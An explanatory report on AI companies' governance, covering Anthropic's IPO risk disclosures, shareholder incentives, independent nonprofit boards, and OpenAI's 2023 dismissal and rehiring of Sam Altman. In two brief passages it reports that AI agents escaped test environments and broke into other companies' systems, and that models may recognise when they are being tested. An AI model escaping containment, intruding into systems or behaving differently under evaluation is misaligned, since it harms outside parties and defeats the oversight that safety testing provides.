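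Profit is less clear than it sounds, however. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic had an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a total loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the total loss was an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which thezvi attributes to the rising value of the company's stock. An investor can at least trace how one figure leads to another, while no comparable accounts exist to measure the benefit to humanity.

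A board with a public mission can still measure parts of that mission, such as whether the company ran its safety tests and reported the results honestly. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that a chief executive had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said none was required. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. Directors can enforce such a rule without calculating how much good the company does. But the rule wouldn't help them much with the harder decision about what to do when the tests are finished and the evidence is mixed.

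### Customers, lawsuits and disclosure

Unsafe products can also be bad for business. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research says in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models matter to investors because they affect whether a company can grow. Anthropic warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The damage would come quickly, because many of its customers can stop spending at any time and the five largest provide about a quarter of its revenue.

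AI companies also lose sales when they delay new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic says its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less cautious competitors. If it held back a new model for six months, it would spend that time selling older models, and in earlier cycles most of its customers' spending had already shifted away from models that old.

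Customers care most about their own safety. A bank would stop using a model that leaked its records, but it has less reason to stop if the same model helped a stranger attack a hospital. The hospital could sue, but it would have to trace the attack to the model and probably show that the developer was careless, which could take years. Courts might eventually make carelessness expensive, and a developer that expects this will take more care now. But the threat of lawsuits works best for harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for.

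Investors' recent behaviour offers little evidence that markets punish safety failures. In the months before Anthropic's listing, leading developers disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic still sold its shares above the target range. Its expected value had fallen from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion, but Yeni Şafak links the fall to slowing growth and competition from cheaper models.

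Another advantage is that a company listed on the stock market must disclose its important risks and can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Risks took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of Anthropic's draft prospectus, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic also admitted that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. Regulators and the public can now read these disclosures too. OpenAI, which has put off its listing, has not had to publish a similar document.

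In its prospectus, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't say what it cost, though it had said separately that safety took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July. thezvi thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Long lists of warnings also help protect a company if shareholders later claim it misled them. Investors who dislike what they read can sell, which may lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, but they can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

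### When the harm is larger than the company

Shareholders have limited liability, which means they can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. This makes people willing to invest in businesses they don't run. It also means that shareholders don't bear the full cost of a very large accident.

In an illustrative example, a developer worth $1 trillion expects to earn $20 billion from releasing a new model, but there is a 1% risk that the release causes $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. Even if victims' lawsuits made the company worthless, shareholders would lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $10 billion. On average, they come out at least $10 billion ahead, while other people bear at least $90 billion of the expected harm. The release makes society worse off unless the model brings customers and others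 at least $80 billion of benefits beyond the company's earnings.

A board that faithfully served shareholders' financial interests could approve this release without being careless or dishonest. Closer monitoring by investors would not help, because well-informed investors would want the $10 billion. A clearer focus on profit would make the board more likely to go ahead.

Shareholders have less incentive to gamble when the company is worth more. If the developer were worth $2 trillion, their maximum expected loss would be $20 billion, enough to cancel out their gain. If it were worth $100 billion, they would risk only $1 billion. A company in financial trouble therefore has the most reason to gamble. Owners may also care about more than money, and they have a strong personal reason for caution because a catastrophe large enough to kill everyone would kill them too. But each has only one life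 at stake in a decision that could affect billions of people.

Jensen accepted that maximising a company's value doesn't serve society when the company can harm others, and thought governments should handle such cases. A government could forbid a company to release a dangerous model, or require enough insurance to cover the harm. If it did so effectively, investor control would be much safer. But the public would then be relying on regulators, who would have to understand the danger before the company released the model.

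### Investors who own the whole market

Many large investors hold shares in thousands of companies, so a disaster at one AI developer could reduce the value of their other holdings. The legal scholar Madison Condon argued in 2020 that this gives big fund managers a financial reason to press oil companies to cut emissions. The same reasoning could apply to AI developers.

Suppose that $3 trillion of the $10 trillion of harm in the example fell on other listed companies. Investors who owned the whole market would have $4 trillion at risk, including the value of the developer. They would oppose the release because their expected loss would be $40 billion, twice the expected earnings. The table shows how high the risk of disaster could be before each group's expected loss exceeded the $20 billion in expected earnings, leaving aside any other benefits of the model.

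| Whose losses count | Amount at risk | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors who own only the developer | $1 trillion | 2% |
| Investors who own the whole market | $4 trillion | 0.5% |
| Everyone | $10 trillion | 0.2% |

Diversified investors come much closer to the public's position than the developer's other owners do. They would still accept a risk of 0.3% or 0.4%, which is more than the public would accept. How close they come depends on how much of the harm affects company profits. Deaths and the loss of political freedom may barely affect share prices, especially in countries where these investors own little. Their portfolios also include chipmakers, cloud providers and other businesses that could profit from the release.

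Fund managers may not act on this interest even when it is strong. A fund that hired experts to examine a developer's safety tests would pay the full cost, while every competing fund would share the benefit. Funds that track an index also can't easily sell the shares of a company they distrust.

Diversified investors also have few votes at the developers they would need to influence. By the end of 2026, index-tracking funds may buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering was only about 5% of the company, so those purchases would amount to less than 2% of Anthropic. Anthropic's seven founders can outvote these funds on general matters, and their combined stake in this one company was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price.

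## What is the case for an independent board with a public mission?

Even investors who own shares across the whole market would accept a higher risk of disaster than the public would, because many of the worst harms barely affect share prices. Supporters of nonprofit oversight want directors who own no shares in the developer to decide whether to take such a risk.

Premise 1: Some harms from advanced AI would fall on people who are neither the developer's customers nor its owners.

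Premise 2: Directors who gain nothing from a release can give those harms their full weight.

Premise 3: A legal duty to a public mission lets directors refuse profit without breaching a duty to shareholders.

Conclusion: When profit and public safety conflict, directors with no financial stake and a duty to the mission should decide.

*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, contains the fullest version of this argument. Its signatories, who included legal experts and former OpenAI employees, wanted to stop OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan a month later.

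Developers themselves accept that AI could harm outsiders. OpenAI, for example, has warned that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". A hospital that loses its network in an AI-assisted attack may never have dealt with the developer, and so would have had no chance to demand better safeguards.

Directors without shares also have less reason to gamble. In the earlier example of a risky release, the developer's owners would accept a risk of disaster ten times as high as the public would. A director whose pay doesn't depend on the release has no financial reason to side with the owners.

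A director without shares has no financial reason to side with the public, just as they have none to side with investors. The public would blame the board for a disaster, but few people would notice if a medicine arrived a year late because the board had delayed a model. This could make directors too cautious, and having nothing to gain could make them inattentive. The argument for an independent board works only if directors care about the mission, and removing their financial stake doesn't ensure that they do.

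The legal duty determines whose interests directors must put first. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". The signatories argue that the nonprofit had to pursue its mission even if the business never made a profit. They add that the nonprofit could have offered AGI at subsidised prices or handed control of it to a government body under the structure of the time. Directors who answered to shareholders would find either choice very hard to defend.

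The contrast is smaller for less dramatic decisions, because courts also largely protect ordinary directors who consider outsiders' interests, as the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) notes. Shareholders might still vote out an ordinary board at the next election for delaying a dangerous model, a risk that an independent board doesn't face if they have no power to remove it.

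### Hansmann's theory of nonprofits

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann tried to explain why nonprofits run so many businesses, such as hospitals, that could also make money for owners. He called his answer "contract failure" (Hwang and Lund, 2025, *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*).

Markets work well when buyers can compare products, agree on terms and check that they got what they paid for. A frail nursing home resident can do little of this. If the home employs fewer nurses at night, the resident may not notice, and a for-profit owner keeps the savings. The people who control a nonprofit can't take those savings as profit, so they have less to gain from lowering the quality of care. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might waste more money than for-profit businesses, but he thought buyers would put up with this when they badly needed a seller they could trust.

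American hospitals fit the theory fairly well. Only 1,214 of the country's 6,093 hospitals are for-profit, and Hwang and Lund cite evidence that patient care suffered after private equity funds converted nonprofit hospitals into for-profit businesses.

The theory fits AI less well. A company choosing a model can try several on its own documents and compare prices. It can't easily find out how a model behaves in rare situations or whether the developer ran its safety tests honestly, so on safety its position is similar to that of a nursing-home resident. But the theory concerns buyers, and the hospital in the AI-assisted attack wasn't one. A nonprofit carmaker could serve its drivers faithfully by building heavy cars that kill more pedestrians. To protect pedestrians, it would need both a ban on distributing profit and a purpose that includes them.

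Contract failure theory describes OpenAI's early donors better than its customers. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, Ellman (1982) criticised Hansmann for blurring the difference between donors and customers, and argued that contract failure helps to explain only organisations that serve donors. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who pays for famine relief abroad and can't see whether the food arrives. OpenAI's donors likewise paid for benefits to strangers, while its customers today pay for a product they use themselves.

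The ban on distributing profit also covers less of OpenAI than of a nonprofit nursing home. It applies to the nonprofit, but OpenAI Group can pay profits to its shareholders without a cap. Many of the employees who build and test the models own shares, so they can still gain from cutting corners, and the nonprofit's directors have to notice and stop them if they do.

Even a complete ban on taking profits may not make an organisation honest. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profit firms. Nonprofit managers may still want higher salaries, a larger organisation or an easier life.

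Hwang and Lund think a mission can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve at other companies. They start from companies that Hansmann's theory doesn't explain, such as the car-parts maker Mahle, which a foundation owns almost entirely even though customers can judge the parts themselves. They argue that a purpose people believe in gives managers direction, motivates employees and helps outsiders hold the company to its promises. People believe in it partly because the company gives up profit for it. By that reasoning, an AI developer that has visibly delayed a product for its mission deserves more trust than one that has only published a mission statement.

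### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI worried that developers racing to finish would leave too little time for safety. Suppose the leading project expects to build AGI in 18 months but wants another six months for safety tests. If OpenAI is three months behind, the project would lose its lead by running the tests. If OpenAI stops and lends the project its researchers and computers, the project can complete the tests and still finish first. But a third developer four months behind could also overtake the project during the tests. OpenAI's promise to stop and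 help therefore works best when there are few competitors, or when most of them make the same promise.

A company's investors would strongly object if it kept a promise to abandon its work and help a rival. They put in money largely because of what they expect the company to build, so directors with a duty to them could hardly keep that promise. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could, because OpenAI's Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if the company's work helps others to achieve it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented this promise and a cap on profits as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. It said the cap reduced the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for the sake of unlimited gains.

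OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns in 2025. Its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI, and to help that rival instead, was always loose. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, although rivals keep their progress secret. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety, would be an obvious candidate, but OpenAI could always say it disagreed with Anthropic's values. The rival would also have to accept the help, and an agreement between two leading companies to stop competing might break competition law.

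Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles no longer included the promise, but the Charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website in late June. A competitor deciding whether to spend six more months on safety tests would be unwise to count on the promise.

### Weaknesses of an independent board

Directors of a nonprofit often have other jobs and rely mainly on what the company's managers show them. Griffin points out that OpenAI's nonprofit wasn't building the technology, so it could provide only limited oversight without taking part in daily operations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that this distance may have kept the board from foreseeing how employees and Microsoft would react when it dismissed Altman in 2023.

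Part-time directors appointed by investors have much the same problem. Either kind of board can hire its own experts and question safety staff without the chief executive in the room. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, but it needs people it trusts to interpret the test results. Directors who worked at the company every week would know more, though they might also come to see its problems the way its managers do.

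Accountability is a harder problem, because many nonprofit boards choose their own successors and a group of like-minded people can keep control for decades. Shareholders can't remove them, and Hwang and Lund say state attorneys general usually lack the resources and incentives to watch them closely. The independence that lets a board resist investors also protects it when it is lazy or wrong. One remedy is for an outside body to choose the directors, as the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences does for the foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg. An academy could do the same for an AI developer, though companies and politicians would then have a reason to lobby it.

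A broad mission also gives directors little guidance. The aim of benefiting all of humanity could justify releasing a model that speeds up medical research, or withholding it because it might help someone make a weapon. OpenAI has also changed how it words its mission. In its original certificate of incorporation, it mentioned funding research and said it would seek to share technology openly "when applicable". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the company cut its mission statement in 2024 to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety.

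*Not for Private Gain* cites a Delaware rule that a charity's directors may not do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to its purpose. Selling the company to a director's cousin for a tenth of its value would clearly break that rule, but a disputed model release probably wouldn't. A specific duty, such as publishing test results before every release, would constrain the directors more than a general purpose does.

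Even a well-informed board with a precise mission controls only one company. If it withholds a model for six months and a less careful rival releases an equally capable one after two, the public gets at most two months of protection. The rival also gains customers, whose money helps it build the next model. The board can achieve more when its company is ahead, because it can delay a new danger for as long as the lead lasts and use that time to warn hospitals or develop safeguards that other companies can copy.

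The problem of careless rivals matters more to when a board should delay a release than to who should sit on the board. Directors whose mission is for AI to go well may release a model if they think delay would help a more careless rival, while directors who serve investors may release it regardless. But a mission-bound board might convince itself to release every time, since releasing models also keeps the company rich.

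### Danish companies owned by foundations

The best evidence on independent boards outside AI comes from Denmark, where many founders have given their companies to industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that hold a controlling stake in a business. The gift is irrevocable, and the foundation's directors usually choose their own successors. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest corporations, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company A. P. Møller-Maersk. The foundations' directors receive fixed fees and no share options.

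Earlier studies that Hansmann and Thomsen summarise found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable on average as comparable companies with ordinary investors. If managers worked hard only when shareholders watched them, the foundation-owned companies should have done badly. The comparison is difficult, though, because in several industries they are much larger than any investor-owned competitor.

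Hansmann and Thomsen compared the foundations that own 110 companies, scoring each foundation on how far its structure encouraged directors to think like the company's owners. Companies whose foundations scored higher performed better. They couldn't tell from the data whether these directors were harder for managers to win over or identified more strongly with the founder's role.

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared survival and long-term planning at 394 foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others, using annual data from 2003 to 2012. Foundation-owned companies had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, against 10% for the rest. Equity, meaning the owners' money rather than borrowed money, financed an average of 52% of their assets, against 42% at the other companies.

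The gap in survival arises partly because founders usually give foundations businesses that have already succeeded, so many early failures never enter the foundation-owned group. Foundation-owned companies were also no less likely than family firms to close or merge, once the researchers allowed for differences such as size and profitability. On an index of long-term behaviour from 0 to 1, they scored 0.48, barely above the 0.46 for other companies.

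One result counts against the worry that directors without shares don't watch managers. Foundation-owned companies changed managers less often overall, but their rate of changing managers rose more after a year of losses than other companies' did, though this difference was not clear among large firms. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the research, and foundations have an interest in such findings.

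A company's annual accounts show its losses but not the safety tests it skipped. Danish law also doesn't require an industrial foundation to have a charitable purpose. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, puts the continuation of the company first and supports good causes out of the remaining profits. So although the Danish studies show that directors without shares can look after a business, they don't test whether such directors would give up a profitable product to protect strangers. A board that identified strongly with its company's success might be especially reluctant to do so.

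### Hershey and Ben & Jerry's

American examples are rarer because a 1969 tax law prevents private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. One exception is the Milton Hershey School Trust, which holds most of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company.

In July 2002 the Hershey trust's trustees announced that they wanted to sell the company. More than half of the trust's wealth was in Hershey shares, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, objected that a sale would harm the local community and won a court order against it. The trustees turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, and the share price fell back to $65.

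Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder value. According to Hwang and Lund, Klick and Sitkoff also concluded that it kept the trust from diversifying its investments and left society worse off. The estimate is based on share prices, which don't include what the town might have lost if a new owner had closed the factories there.

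The episode shows that an outside official can hold an independent board to account. But the attorney general protected the interests of the town rather than those of the school the trust was meant to serve. An attorney general who supervised an AI developer might likewise put jobs in the state ahead of protecting people elsewhere from harm by the developer's models.

Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, had an independent board with much less power. When Unilever bought the company for $326 million in 2000, it agreed that this board would protect the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finances and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept selling ice cream in the territories.

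The Ben & Jerry's board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the arrangement, and the board and Unilever settled in December 2022. Ben & Jerry's sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its political statements, which Unilever denied. The board had a mission and a contract, but Unilever ran the business and could sell parts of it. OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position because it appoints every director of OpenAI Group.

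### Independent control and the need for capital

A Danish foundation typically receives an established company from a founder near the end of a career. Such a company can pay for much of its growth from its own profits. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that the company could have limited access to capital if it relies on its own money and refuses to dilute the foundation's ownership. OpenAI can't afford to refuse dilution because it is losing billions of dollars a quarter.

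An AI developer can raise hundreds of billions of dollars without letting investors choose its directors. It can copy Hershey's trust and Novo Nordisk's foundation, which each own a minority of the company but control it through shares with extra votes. If OpenAI Group increased its share count by 25% and the nonprofit bought none of the new shares, the nonprofit's stake would fall from the 26% it held in October 2025 to about 21%, but it would still appoint the whole board.

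A foundation's patience is harder for an AI developer to copy. The board of a profitable, foundation-owned Danish company can accept a bad year without asking anyone for money. A developer's board that delays a model has to consider whether investors will still fund the next round, even if they will never have a vote. The developer can ease this pressure by raising more than it needs when markets are strong.

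A developer could also look for investors who care about the mission. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses bonds that a company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would make it costly for shareholders to turn the company away from its mission. But a lender who expects no repayment if the company meets its goals is close to being a donor, and OpenAI turned to investors because donors gave too little.

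## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit announced that it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The following Tuesday it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Much of the detail became public only in 2025 and 2026, through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Some of the people involved testified in court, and others gave depositions, which are sworn answers to lawyers' questions before the trial.

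### The directors and their powers

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors who held no equity in it, according to the announcement OpenAI (2023) published that Friday.

The day before, Sutskever and the three outside directors had signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document, which became public with the trial evidence. Altman and Brockman took no part in the decision. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman chaired the board but didn't know what the other directors were doing.

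| Director | Position in November 2023 | Decision on Altman | Board seat after Altman's return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Took no part | Lost it; regained it in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Took no part | Lost it |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | For dismissal | Left |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | For dismissal | Stayed |
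| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | For dismissal | Left |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security | For dismissal | Left |

The nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did, including its business. Its board could dismiss the chief executive and change its own membership without asking investors. A majority of the six-member board was four votes, so the three outside directors needed at least one more vote to act.

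Even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could neither elect a director nor veto the dismissal. An investor that disagreed with the board could withhold further money or try to hire the staff.

### The complaints that Sutskever and Murati gathered

Murati's written complaints about Altman went back to at least September 2022. In a document she apparently shared with him, she wrote that constant panic about projects and people was causing chaos, and that staff kept having to change priorities. She also wrote that the company's main goal was to reach $100 million in revenue, and that Altman didn't think it mattered how. According to Field, Murati stood by these criticisms in her deposition and called her concerns "completely management related". She also testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology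 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which made a vote feasible. In court in 2026, he said he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to 97.9 WEVE.

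Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The outside directors discussed the concerns with Sutskever and asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo.

On the first page of a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He testified that Murati had given him most or all of the screenshots. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

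Some of the examples in the memo were about how Altman managed conflicts between senior staff. Sutskever wrote that Altman had told him and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Before Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic, he had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting those conditions.

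In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on how he knew these things. He had written, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its head for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to other people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to certain employees, but he didn't know whether they had.

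### What the directors said about Altman's candour

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media rather than from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal. She said she was used to the board not being informed. Shivon Zilis, an earlier OpenAI director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without communicating with it. Musk, who sued OpenAI, is the father of four of Zilis's children, and she now works for his company Neuralink.

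The directors' reasons also reportedly included Altman's ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund. Field lists the stake among the matters on which Altman had allegedly lied to the board or left things out. This press account is less detailed than the sworn testimony about ChatGPT.

Several witnesses described problems with safety reviews. OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board was meant to examine new models before release. In her deposition, Murati said Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", Futurism reports.

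Sutskever's memo described what seems to be the same episode and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. But he had heard the story from Murati, so his memo and her testimony both rest on her account of what Altman said. He never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and he told OpenAI's lawyer that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned nothing that changed his view of the episode, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

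In another episode, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified about this at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to follow its safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful.

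Local News Matters reports that McCauley testified that the board's concerns fell into "buckets", including Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies and worries that senior leaders had raised. The directors had also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. Toner likewise said that no single event had led to the decision to fire Altman, and described "a pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and his resistance to the board.

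Altman disputes claims that he lied or misled people. He told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Musk's lawyer asked again whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he found it strange for an OpenAI director to do this and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether the board should ask Toner to leave, and supported the idea at least at one point. Within weeks he was working with Toner to remove Altman.

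The directors also came to disagree about what Altman had told them during this dispute. McCauley testified that he had misrepresented her position on removing Toner, according to AIChief's second-hand account of the trial. The paper thus gave Altman a reason to want Toner off the board and the outside directors another reason to doubt what he told them.

### Friday and Saturday: the dismissal

OpenAI's board said on 17 November that it had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The board had reached this conclusion after a review, but it gave no examples. It also said that Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job and report to Murati.

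Brockman resigned from the company the same day. By evening, The Information had reported three more departures, including Pachocki's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup".

Microsoft began preparing for more people to leave OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours the company had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and potentially many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar.

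OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she might be right, but didn't think OpenAI was in them.

Over the weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The public account comes from Sutskever's deposition, in which he said that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had contacted the other first. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic.

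Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, though he didn't know what they were. The talks ended almost as soon as they began. He thought they took place on the Saturday but said they might have been on the Sunday.

### Sunday: a second interim chief executive

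Murati ran OpenAI for only two days. Toner testified that Murati didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to find out which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have helped legitimize the decision by telling her staff that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to it.

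Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive despite her complaints, and that she had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully. She feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

From early Sunday evening until Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to a new "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. At about 2:30 a.m., Altman asked which way the talks were going, because Nadella and others were anxious. Murati replied that things were going very badly. The directors had explained to her why Altman couldn't be chief executive and wanted someone new in place that night. Altman asked why they had spent all weekend saying they wanted him back.

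The new chief executive was Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. He held the job from 19 to 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. In a statement on Sunday, the directors stood by Altman's dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and said his behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was not signing what appears to have been this statement.

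### Monday: Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter

Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and it offered to hire OpenAI's other employees. Nadella later testified that he had offered to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, but he called the directors' handling of the matter "amateur city". According to California Insider, he said he had wanted to help the board regain control of OpenAI's employees because a mass departure would have been very bad for both companies.

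OpenAI's employees wrote to the board to demand that its members resign and that Altman and Brockman return, and threatened to leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary otherwise. They wrote that the board's process had jeopardised their work and undermined the mission, and they objected to its decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive.

Field reports that more than 750 employees signed within days. Good Morning America reports that nearly all of about 800 employees signed, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) puts the share at over 90%. These figures are consistent, since 750 is about 94% of 800.

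Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman four days earlier, signed too. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

The employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal had cast doubt on a pending sale of billions of dollars of their shares. How much this influenced those who signed is uncertain, because they could also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or concern for their work. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his own equity, and Sutskever said he had not. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say how much he thought the equity was worth.

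Early that morning, Murati had texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. When Scott asked whether it was real this time, she said it seemed so and mentioned Sutskever's signature. She later asked Nadella for a public statement of support for OpenAI's team, so that the company wouldn't lose researchers to Musk or Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

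### Tuesday: the terms of Altman's return

On 21 November, OpenAI agreed to rehire Altman as chief executive and to bring back Brockman, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat, according to Robison (2023).

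Quora, D'Angelo's company, was a large customer of OpenAI. 9to5Mac (2024) quotes the explanation that OpenAI had found it helpful to have a customer on the board. The new board promised an independent investigation into what had happened.

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI had "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. When she left the board, she wrote that the directors had not been motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work. She did not explain their reasons more fully at the time.

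### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever and other former directors and OpenAI executives. It looked at the management and governance complaints made to the old board and at further issues it found during the review.

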